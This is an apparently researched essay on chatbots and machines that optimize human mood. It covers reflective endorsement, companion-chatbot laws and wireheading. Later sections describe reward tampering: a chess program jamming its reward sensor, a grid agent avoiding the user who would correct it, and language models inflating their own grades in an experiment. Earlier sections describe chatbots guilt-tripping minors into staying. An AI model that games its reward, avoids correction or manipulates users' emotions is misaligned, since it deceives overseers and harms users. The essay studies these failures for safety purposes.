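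Requiring agreement from every self handles Bob's case worst. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD counts every cognitive state that some policy could produce, even if only a bad policy would produce it. If a system could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, that possible self could veto lessons in how to check a source, even though it may never exist. Doing nothing always passes, and it is the only option that passes in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD may be too conservative, and suggest that if no action is clearly good for someone, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice.

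We could weigh the selves against one another instead of giving each a veto. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to use a weighted combination of a person's past, present and expected future values. With equal weights, the nurse's earlier and later selves add up to +1, but if we also count the self who would have developed without the chatbot, the total is −1. We therefore have to decide which selves to include before weighing can settle her case. Even then, the nurse and the man get the same result, because their numbers are the same.

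A more promising reply returns to Frankfurt. The man who dreads going outside also wants to stop dreading it, whereas the nurse never wanted to want her friends less. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that designers can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by learning people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express these only indirectly, since $R_\theta$ rates steps in the world and not the move from one $\theta$ to another. They suggest extending the model so that people could rate such moves explicitly.

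This also helps with education. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people so much that they cannot know beforehand what the result will be like. A student who has never cared for poetry can't judge whether she would be better off loving it, but she can decide to take the course and find out. She endorses the method and the general direction in advance, provided that she can stop.

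The alternative, keeping people as they are, has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated a population in which each person has an AI assistant that keeps a running average of her past values and pulls her toward it. When the strength of the pull was fixed, the simulated people adapted too slowly as their world changed. The researchers built the pull into the simulation, so the result shows what would happen if assistants had this influence, not whether they have it.

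Some people need help they don't want at any level. The willing addict, for example, has no second-order wish to recover, so a system that follows his wishes will leave him addicted. Kanwal and Tran concede that how a person would have developed without intervention is an inadequate baseline when that development involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Supporters of endorsement can reply that a rule for chatbots needn't bind doctors, teachers or courts, whom we can question and hold responsible. That seems right, but it means reflective endorsement cannot be the only principle governing how people change one another.

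### What counts as reflection

A designer who wants to use meta-preferences has to find out what they are, and "on reflection" doesn't specify how. Suppose the nurse endorses her new contentment. We can ask whether she endorses the standard by which she judged it, then whether she endorses the standard behind that one, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the replies to this regress into two groups. Frankfurt and others look for a mental structure that makes further questions unnecessary, such as wholehearted identification with a desire. Dworkin and others look at how the person arrived at her view. The second approach is easier to turn into a rule for a company, because a company controls what its chatbot tells people and whether it hurries them.

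Others doubt that reflection deserves this authority. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that autonomy depends on whether a person's actions flow from her substantive commitments, not on any procedure of rational reflection. If friendship is such a commitment for the nurse, withdrawing from her friends might not be autonomous even if she could defend it calmly. Franklin and colleagues add that some people think their true preferences emerge at more emotional times. They also point out that the choice of an ideal procedure is itself a meta-preference. A reasonable test would let people decide partly for themselves how to reflect, for example by writing in a diary or arguing with a sister.

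Software can help people reflect on what they value. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which a language model helps each user work out their values through dialogue, and the system then learns from the result. The method is based on the idea that people form preferences about a new situation as they think about it, rather than already having them. The danger is that the model can influence these preferences through the questions it chooses, even if nobody intends it to. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people judge a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent.

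People's considered answers also vary when nobody is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

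If someone gives an uncharacteristic answer one time in five, a single question about endorsement is a poor test. If the errors were independent, taking the majority of three answers would cut the error rate to about 10%, and taking the majority of five would cut it to about 6%. Repeating the question does not help when a system is pushing all the answers in the same direction.

A stable answer isn't necessarily a more thoughtful one, either. In the kidney study, people who weighed more factors were less consistent, and so were people who took longer to respond, even after Keswani and colleagues accounted for how difficult the choice was. Some participants seemed to simplify their method over the sessions, while others changed their answers more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from better judgment and ignore those that come from tiredness,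 but they conclude that a record of choices is not enough to tell the two apart. Companies would also have to ask people for their reasons. Participants in the study were making decisions about strangers, so we can't assume that people are equally inconsistent about their own lives.

Reflection can also give different results at different times. Petersen imagines someone who looks back on a period when she was happy but deceived and decides, with full information, that it was not good for her. Years later, with the same information but different values, she decides that it was. Sumner's theory doesn't specify which judgment has authority. Kanwal and Tran choose a fixed date, $T$, and admit that the verdict depends on it. A company that chooses the date can pick one when its users are still enthusiastic. Kanwal and Tran mention asking over a longer window instead, which would make it harder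 to pick a favorable time.

### A developer's version

Claude's Constitution already treats users' reliance on Claude as acceptable when they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, in which case her reliance is acceptable. It may not be if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

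This test is much less formal than Kanwal and Tran's condition. Claude has to estimate what the person would think, and nobody measures her dissatisfaction or sets a tolerance. The advantage is that Claude can consider what she has said about her own goals and doesn't have to wait until time $T$. But the system making the judgment is also the one influencing her. If the nurse's chatbot applied this test after six months, it would have to rely mostly on her recent messages, which she wrote after it had already helped change her.

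## The case for keeping mood out of the objective

Some people think a chatbot's training should not reward it for raising its user's mood score, which would avoid the problem of the chatbot judging its own influence. The chatbot could still respond to a user's distress, for example by suggesting a crisis line. People hold this view because of beliefs about what doctors are for, belief in a right over one's own mind, or distrust of the companies that run the systems, and these reasons lead to rules of different strictness.

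### What doctors are for

Damiaan Denys switched off the settings that had made his patient happy, and told a newspaper that keeping them would put doctors "in the business of trading happiness". Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered deep brain stimulation for depression, has said she aims to bring patients from "minus 10 to 0". Schermer quotes an ethics code, drafted by the Neuromodulation Society, that likewise allows the surgery only to restore normal function and relieve distress.

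This argument caps mood instead of removing it from the objective. If $m$ is a patient's mood on a scale from −10 to 10, a device built to Mayberg's description would pursue

$$R = \min(m, 0)$$

which is the smaller of the two numbers. The device gains nothing by moving someone from 0 to 6. Below zero, though, it tries to raise mood like any other mood device, and it depends just as much on an accurate sensor.

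Schermer replies that the goals of medicine can't set a strict limit, because they depend on what counts as health. If health is the normal functioning of our species, making Denys's patient happy without reducing her compulsions was not medicine. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt calls people healthy when they can realize their vital goals. Happiness is a vital goal for many people, so on his definition the current may have made her healthier. But his definition also implies that an athlete who longs to be a great high jumper and keeps failing is unhealthy. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which would bring almost any improvement into medicine.

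Doctors also do things that cure no disease, such as prescribing beta blockers for stage fright. Schermer notes that this doesn't prove the practice is right, and still sees grounds for restraint because surgeons' time is scarce and doctors have no training in advising people about their life goals.

Only some of this applies to software. A chatbot can easily talk to one more person, so scarcity hardly matters. Lack of training matters more, since the engineers who set a chatbot's objective are no better qualified than doctors to decide how cheerful somebody should be. The bigger difficulty is that a chatbot has no settled role. People use the same one as a tutor, a search engine and a confidant, and a companion app may advertise that it will cheer them up. The argument from role therefore applies to an app that presents itself as treatment but has little bearing on other chatbots.

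### A right over one's own mind

Other critics think some interference with a mind is wrong however much good it does. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The right to mental integrity would protect people from unauthorized changes to their neural activity that could directly harm them.

*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) drops the requirement of harm from the definition of mental integrity. People have mental integrity when nobody can read, spread or alter their mental states and brain data without their consent "in order to condition the individual in any way". A company could therefore violate this right, as it could violate cognitive liberty, by making a change that the person enjoys but did not consent to.

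Lavazza draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's warning that if freedom means being ruled by one's "true" self, anyone who claims to know that self can override what a person actually wants and call it freedom. The warning also applies to a system that acts on its guess about what its user would endorse on reflection.

But Lavazza's definition allows machines to change a person's mood, provided the person consents. Lavazza also wants it to cover cognitive liberty as Bublitz defines it, which a patient exercises by asking for a mood implant. So mental integrity lets adults refuse such changes, and it supports a complete ban only for people who cannot consent or don't know that anything is happening to them. Many chatbot users may not know when a system changes their mood.

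Lavazza would also build the right into hardware, so that neural implants detect any unauthorized reading or alteration of brain data, alert the user and can stop it. This might work against a hacker but would do much less against the manufacturer, which decides what the device treats as authorized.

### Who gains when a mood changes

The third argument is about power. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to favor the moods that keep them there, and it can test thousands of variations on people who don't know they are being tested. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites a memo from the sponsor of a new state law. The memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users stop using them, so that the users feel guilty and continue. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, a think tank, argues that advertising adds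 to the problem by rewarding emotional dependency.

A chatbot can adapt to one person and steer their feelings for years, while a film is the same for everyone in the audience and ends after two hours. Few people would forbid filmmakers or supermarkets to steer feelings for profit, but that tolerance need not extend to chatbots. Good intentions offer limited protection, because a new owner could reset the weights in LUCID's music recommender to favor engagement.

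The argument from power gives little reason to keep mood out of the objective of a device run by a public hospital that earns nothing from its use. But anyone who accepts the argument should want engagement out of the objective as well. Suppose a company removes mood but keeps minutes of use. If lonely people talk for longer, training can still favor replies that keep them lonely.

### What lawmakers have done

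In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service that very few countries had proposed laws on AI companions and that the EU had no laws specific to them. Several governments have since acted, mostly to protect children.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and organizations that supply or use AI in the EU | No manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm; no inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans in effect since February 2025 |
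| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependency; no reuse of earlier conversations by default; risk assessment before launch | Proposal |
| New York S9051B | Most chatbots, when the user is under 18 or the company hasn't checked | None of twelve "unsafe" features | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
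| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Notices that the user is talking to an AI; safeguards on suicide and self-harm; break reminders for minors | In effect since January 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Services that simulate human personality and emotional interaction | No excessive catering to users, induced dependence or damage to real relationships; safety evaluations | In effect since July 15, 2026 |
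| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology | UNESCO's member states | Explicit consent and transparency; no non-therapeutic use on children | Adopted November 2025; not binding |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover an employer's chatbot that guesses a worker's mood from what she writes. The UNESCO recommendation warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity, but each government decides whether to turn that advice into law.

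The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* dates from September 17, 2026. Its duties on chatbots would apply unless the company had established that the user was over 18, according to Galissaire's (2026) *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, and the authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce them. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, announced that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The public could comment until November 26. A summary of the responses will go to the Parliament and the Council, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Both have yet to debate and adopt the law.

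The proposal would bar children under 13 from holding accounts on most social media but let them use AI companions through parental controls. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) questions how much parents can do. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children and 1,138 parents, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose chatbots at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use.

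New York went further than Brussels has proposed to. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* prohibits unsafe companion features for minors. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include outputs that suggest the chatbot is human, imply a relationship with the user, make emotional appeals or flatter the user. The definition of a companion covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026), with exemptions for uses such as customer service. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

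Covering nearly every chatbot has the advantage of including the general-purpose ones that teenagers confide in. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) criticizes a British plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, because the chatbot teenagers confide in most is ChatGPT, which they don't treat as a romantic partner.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, relies on warnings and crisis procedures. Its sponsor first wanted to ban rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals to keep users engaged, but legislators removed the ban. A Fudan University report describes the bargaining between industry and regulators over the California and New York AI companion laws as "subtractive revision". In September 2026 California added a second law, SB 1119, which requires risk assessments and independent audits of chatbots that children use.

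China's wording is the broadest. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* quotes rules under which AI tools may not "excessively cater to users", induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. A draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to regulating objectives, because it forbade companies to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a design goal.

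### Design or outcome

Lawmakers can regulate a product's design or its effects on users, and the AI Act's ban on manipulation does some of both. It applies to manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting behavior, so regulators need not prove intent. But they have to show that the technique impaired someone's ability to decide, changed the decision and caused or was likely to cause significant harm, so the ban may never cover a chatbot that makes a thousand people slightly more dependent.

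New York's rule is much easier to apply, since an investigator can read a transcript and see whether the chatbot told a child that it missed her, and nobody has to show that she became dependent. But the rule also catches harmless behavior. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement or illegal flattery. The law covers features that produce the listed behavior "at any point" in an interaction, so a single bad reply might be a violation. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies may restrict tutoring and homework tools in response.

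The trade-off is clearest in rules about memory. New York restricts a chatbot's use of what a minor told it about her health, well-being or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This makes it harder for the chatbot to seem like an old friend. But if a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a candy bar on Tuesday, the chatbot may not be allowed to take the allergy into account. The KIDS Act handles this better because it would let a chatbot use earlier conversations where safety requires it.

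The KIDS Act's central rule restricts design features only if they are "likely to create emotional dependencies", so a company has to predict a design's effects before it knows whether the design is legal. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, humanlike replies that worry the Commission. New York's list does include optimizing for engagement in ways that override safety guardrails. None of these rules plainly forbids training a chatbot on a mood score, so lawmakers have not adopted the view that mood should stay out of the objective, though they share many of its supporters' worries.

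### Every conversation affects mood

An obvious objection is that every conversational system affects its users' moods. A correct answer to a tax question brings relief, and a blunt one may sting. A law against affecting users' feelings would prohibit conversation, so a workable ban can only cover systems that aim to affect them. Similarly, a tutor's job is to teach algebra, though he may be pleased when solving an equation makes a pupil happy.

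It is less clear what counts as the aim of a trained system. If "aim" means what the designers intended, a ban on aiming at users' moods would miss companies whose training rewards flattery by accident.

Defenders can answer by defining the objective as whatever the training rewards. An auditor could collect pairs of replies that give the same correct advice, one plainly and one with a compliment, and check which scores higher. If the replies with compliments regularly score higher, pleasing the user is part of the objective, whatever the company intended. The auditor would need access to the company's reward system, which outsiders rarely have. Deciding that two replies are equally helpful also takes judgment, because encouragement sometimes helps a person act on advice.

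Hedonists have a different complaint, that a machine may not relieve misery if it isn't rewarded for doing so. The reply is that developers can reward it for good conduct instead of good feelings. A helpline can judge its volunteers by whether they listened, asked about danger and offered practical help, rather than by whether callers hang up happier. A chatbot's developers could grade it the same way. They would still have to check how people feel afterward, but they could keep the results out of the reward, as Anderson and colleagues propose to do at first with well-being surveys.

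This reply fails for a depression implant. The implant's purpose is to relieve low mood, and nobody could set its threshold without asking whether the patient felt better. Defenders therefore need an exception for treatment, similar to the medical exception in the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions.

### Deciding what counts as dependency

Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, and promises always to be there. No single message seems harmful, but after several months she may rely on the companion instead of on people, or she may just find it comforting. The same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently, and a company can't observe months of use before launch.

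The survey evidence is inconclusive. In the French survey, 59% of the teenagers who used AI companions felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire cautions that this is a subjective experience, not a diagnosis of addiction. Half of the regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

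*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) goes further. Written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, it advises lawmakers to drop the "addiction" narrative, avoid making sycophancy a scapegoat and leave time limits to parents. By August 2026, US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and Ambrose fears that a patchwork of them would burden companies without protecting children.

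Dependency is hard to measure, which is a good reason not to base fines on it. This difficulty is also an argument for keeping users' mood and time spent out of the objective, since a company can do that without first agreeing on a definition of dependency. Lawmakers could ban the few features that have almost no honest use, such as guilt-tripping someone who is saying goodbye, and require companies to monitor the rest. The KIDS Act would require monitoring after launch, but it exempts small companies, whose products can also be very absorbing.

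### When a companion changes or disappears

Rules can also hurt the people they protect. Italy barred the provider of Replika, a popular companion app, over data protection and age restrictions (Malay Mail, 2026). Soon after the Italian authority first acted in February 2023, the company removed erotic role play from the app, and many adults wrote that their companion had become a stranger. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn it.

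China's rules could cause such losses on a larger scale. According to TechRadar, they were already affecting the companion industry within about a month, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have platforms where people create companions. On January 1, a fifteen-year-old in New York may find that the companion that asked about her exam the week before no longer uses what she told it or claims to miss her. Nobody will have asked her whether she wanted the change, and she may have no one else to talk to about it.

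People also grieve for friends who were good for them, so defenders would be giving a weak reply if they said her grief proves how dependent she was. Parfit's addictive drug suggests a better one. Stopping an addicted person's supply overnight is cruel, but that is a reason to reduce the dose slowly, not to keep giving injections, still less to start injecting other people.

Exempting existing users would spare them the loss, but it would favor the companies that had gotten the most people attached to their products before the deadline. A transition period seems fairer. Companies could announce changes well in advance, make them gradually, let users keep their transcripts and put those who are struggling in touch with a person. Lawmakers could require these steps in the same law that restricts the product.

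Removing mood from the objective could also upset users, because the retrained companion would behave differently. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old one for paying subscribers within days. Some had lost a tool they liked, and others described losing a friend. A company that wants to stop rewarding flattery therefore needs a plan for the people who rely on it.

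## Would maximizing happiness lead to wireheading?

A very capable machine that maximizes human happiness might wirehead, either by corrupting its own measurements or by stimulating people's brains. This is one argument for keeping mood out of the objective, and it predates companion chatbots.

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building a machine that values human happiness. He thought laws like Isaac Asimov's rules for robots would fail because they are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could find loopholes, so he wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into a more powerful machine as its basic values. That machine would learn to do whatever made people happy.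 Hibbard warned against reducing its values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would pursue whatever its recognizer classified as happiness. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a 2008 passage in which he asks whether a network that had learned to recognize smiling faces would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligent machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Its engineers might not notice the problem during development, when the machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people.

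In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard answered that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley from a human face. He thought it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to see the difference. Yudkowsky replied that training examples may not determine how a machine classifies things it has never seen. He added that even a perfect recognizer of human smiles would reward the machine for making as many smiling faces as the available matter allowed.

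Hibbard was right about recognition, since today's language models can easily explain why a molecular smiley isn't a happy person. But this knowledge protects us only if the machine's objective depends on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarized by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine could paralyze their faces into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it could put electrodes in their pleasure centers. Bostrom grants that the machine may understand that its programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

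Aiming at lasting well-being doesn't remove the problem. By 2008 Hibbard wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", but in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) he accepted that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

### What a maximizer would choose

People call all of these scenarios wireheading, but they involve different failures. Yudkowsky's smileys are an example of a *false reading*, in which the measurement rises but nobody feels better. Bostrom's electrodes produce *bare pleasure*, in which people feel better but nothing else in their lives improves. Hibbard's error leads to *altered standards*, in which the machine changes people so that they approve of what it can easily give them.

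Suppose a retired man who lives alone rates his mood at 3 out of 10, and a machine can do one of four things. The numbers are invented. The last column is a score for his life under a theory that counts friendship and knowledge as well as mood.

| What the machine does | Measured mood | Felt mood | Wider well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him join a choir | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Overwrites his ratings (false reading) | 10 | 3 | 3 |
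| Stimulates his reward circuitry (bare pleasure) | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Makes him content to see nobody (altered standards) | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Suppose a machine is built to maximize a lonely man's mood, as measured by the ratings he records in a log. It would overwrite the ratings. If engineers locked the log, it would stimulate his brain with electrodes, and if they prevented that too, it would make him content to see nobody. It would help him join a choir only after they had ruled out every other option. A machine built to maximize the mood he actually feels would start with the electrodes, because changing the ratings wouldn't make him feel better.

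On these numbers, a hedonist would call only the overwriting a failure. They would rank the electrodes as the best option for the man and the choir as the worst of the three that make him feel better. The ranking could change if the stimulation stopped working after a month or made his daughter miserable. A hedonist would also object to altered standards if the machine only got him to *say* he was content, since his felt mood would still be 3.

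People who refuse the experience machine will usually object to the electrodes too. Yudkowsky gives one reason in his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He cares whether people reached their state through their own efforts, even if they would never discover the manipulation.

### Learning values without faking the evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies false readings mathematically. It starts with a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A sufficiently intelligent program would find that it could set its reward sensor to 1 permanently and ignore the chess. The paper proposes a program that uses the reward as evidence of what its designers value instead of maximizing the reward itself.

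Such a program could still fake the evidence. Suppose it can either move to a neutral position, worth 0, or lose on purpose. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its designers value a loss at −1 and a one-third chance that they value it at 1. If it loses and jams the sensor at 1, it will conclude from the reading that they like losing. It therefore expects a value of 1 from cheating and 0 from the neutral move.

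Everitt and Hutter's rule makes the program compare two predictions about every state $s$ that an action might lead to. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will show the reward $r$. $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the designers really value that state at $r$, given what the program now believes about their values. It may take the action only if, for every $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

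Jamming the sensor breaks the rule, because the sensor would certainly show 1, while the program sees only a one-third chance that its designers value a loss that highly. With an honest sensor, losing is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the program plays on. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

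where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s$, $u$ is one possible account of the designers' values, and $C(u)$ is the probability that this account is correct. The sensor reading doesn't appear in the formula, so the program gains nothing by corrupting it. It can still learn. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

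The rule would stop a machine from overwriting the retired man's ratings, but it might allow the electrodes. If the machine's model of him ranks pleasure above everything else, it predicts that he will value the stimulation highly and that a sensor that hasn't been tampered with will show this, so the two predictions agree.

The result is also limited to one action followed by one reward, and it requires the designers to supply two sets of beliefs that agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter also show that a program might learn a goal it can satisfy by deceiving itself, such as getting high readings for their own sake.

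### Tracing the incentive to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies machines that act repeatedly, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A machine can earn reward by influencing something only if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to the reward. It might tamper with its reward function (here a program that turns information into a score), the feedback that updates this program, or the information itself. For example, a self-driving car could tamper with the information by making its GPS receiver falsely report that it had arrived.

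"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" illustrates tampering with a small grid game. The agent's task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favors rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard reinforcement learner uses these tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, and collects everything.

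One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. But if the agent foresees that a correction from the user would change its later behavior, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second agent that ignores this effect when it plans. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

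Hibbard proposed a remedy for tampering with information in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The machine learns a model of the world, and its objective depends on what the model implies, not directly on the sensor. A car with such an objective gains nothing from a false GPS signal if its model shows that it hasn't moved.

### When the reward runs through a human brain

Hibbard's remedy works fairly well against false readings of a person's mood. Overwriting the retired man's ratings wouldn't change the machine's estimate of how he felt. But the machine has to infer mood from evidence such as facial expressions, voices and brain signals, which are often unreliable. If it wrongly treated fast talking as a sign of happiness, it could score well by making him talk fast.

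Judging plans by present standards gives some protection against plans that would alter those standards. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) similarly proposes that a machine evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. If the man wants friends now, making him content without them would not count as a success. But as with objectives under changing preferences, a machine that always deferred to his earlier self could hold him to wishes he had outgrown.

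The protection is also weaker for people than for computers. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the machine's own actions. A person's standards are not private, because they also guide what the person does. Suppose the man wants to be fit but hates running. A machine that evaluated outcomes by his present standards could still gain by making him love running, because he would then run and get fit. He might welcome the change, but the machine would have an incentive to make it even if he didn't.

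Neither remedy prevents a machine from producing bare pleasure. For a robot that collects diamonds, designers can separate the reward function from the part of the world that the robot should improve. If the goal is a person's happiness, the brain circuits that produce the feeling are part of what the machine should improve. A call from the man's daughter and a current from an electrode can both raise the reward by acting on these circuits. Everitt and colleagues say that tampering depends on which conditions the designers intended to hold, so somebody has to decide which ways of making a person happy are acceptable before a causal diagram can represent that decision.

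Engineers sometimes try to protect a reward system by isolating or encrypting it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that these defenses will keep working as machines become more capable. They are even less useful when the reward is a person's feelings, because a machine that comforts someone has to be able to affect how they feel.

### Language models that grade themselves

Small language models already give themselves false grades when those grades determine their reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to summarize news stories, classify film reviews and do single-digit arithmetic. In one version, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but an outside score determined the reward. A third version had no self-grading.

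When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own work, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1. The quality of those summaries, which Africa and Ting measured by comparing them with reference summaries, stayed near 0.05. With outside scoring and no self-grading, quality reached about 0.20. Grade inflation was worst where quality was hardest to judge. The average grade exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews. However, a model can inflate its grades and still do the task, as Mistral did when it got about 75% of its arithmetic right.

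The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grades had no effect on the reward, so only the remaining inflation, roughly 0.37, can be attributed to the incentive. Africa and Ting made cheating very easy, because giving a high grade was one of the model's ordinary actions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would break into a protected reward system. But a company could easily make a similar mistake by letting a chatbot estimate its user's mood and using that estimate as the chatbot's reward. Mood is hard to judge, so we should expect inflation there too.

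### Were the rats happy?

The name "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, according to *Wireheading*, an essay on whether such implants might become a consumer product. People associate the name with real experiments. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported on lever-pressing rats like those Pearce discusses, which preferred electrical brain stimulation to food and sleep. HedWeb adds that a mother rat will abandon her unweaned pups to keep pressing the lever.

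In the early 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of 26 severely mentally ill patients at Tulane University and used recordings to look for the brain's pleasure and pain systems. His patients were too ill for us to infer much about how other people would react. *Wirehead Hedonism*, which defends pursuing pleasure by such means, claims that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively.

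A 1986 case report, retold in Nautilus, describes a middle-aged American woman with unbearable chronic pain. Doctors put an electrode in her thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, and gave her a device to control the current. She found the stimulation erotic, especially near full power, and came to spend whole days using the device. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected to wash, and several times gave herself an irregular heartbeat. By the time her family pressed her to get help, she had an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

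The rats and this woman may not be examples of pure pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting* a reward, the motivation to get it, from *liking* it, the pleasure of having it. Either can change without the other. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to send signals, stop seeking food, but their faces still show the usual signs of enjoyment when researchers put sugar in their mouths. According to HedWeb, the prospect of pressing the lever can also increase a rat's craving without making the reward more pleasant.

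We therefore can't tell how happy the rats were from how often they pressed. The woman's case is better evidence of pleasure, since she said the stimulation felt good, at least early on. But early pleasure doesn't explain two years of pressing, because her craving could have grown while her enjoyment stayed the same or faded. Relief from pain could also explain part of her behavior. At best, she probably felt some real pleasure mixed with a great deal of wanting.

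If the rats mostly wanted the current without enjoying it, even a hedonist should count their stimulation as a failure, because the lever presses gave a false reading of their pleasure. Felt mood under stimulation might then be 4 instead of 9 in the table, and a hedonist would prefer the choir.

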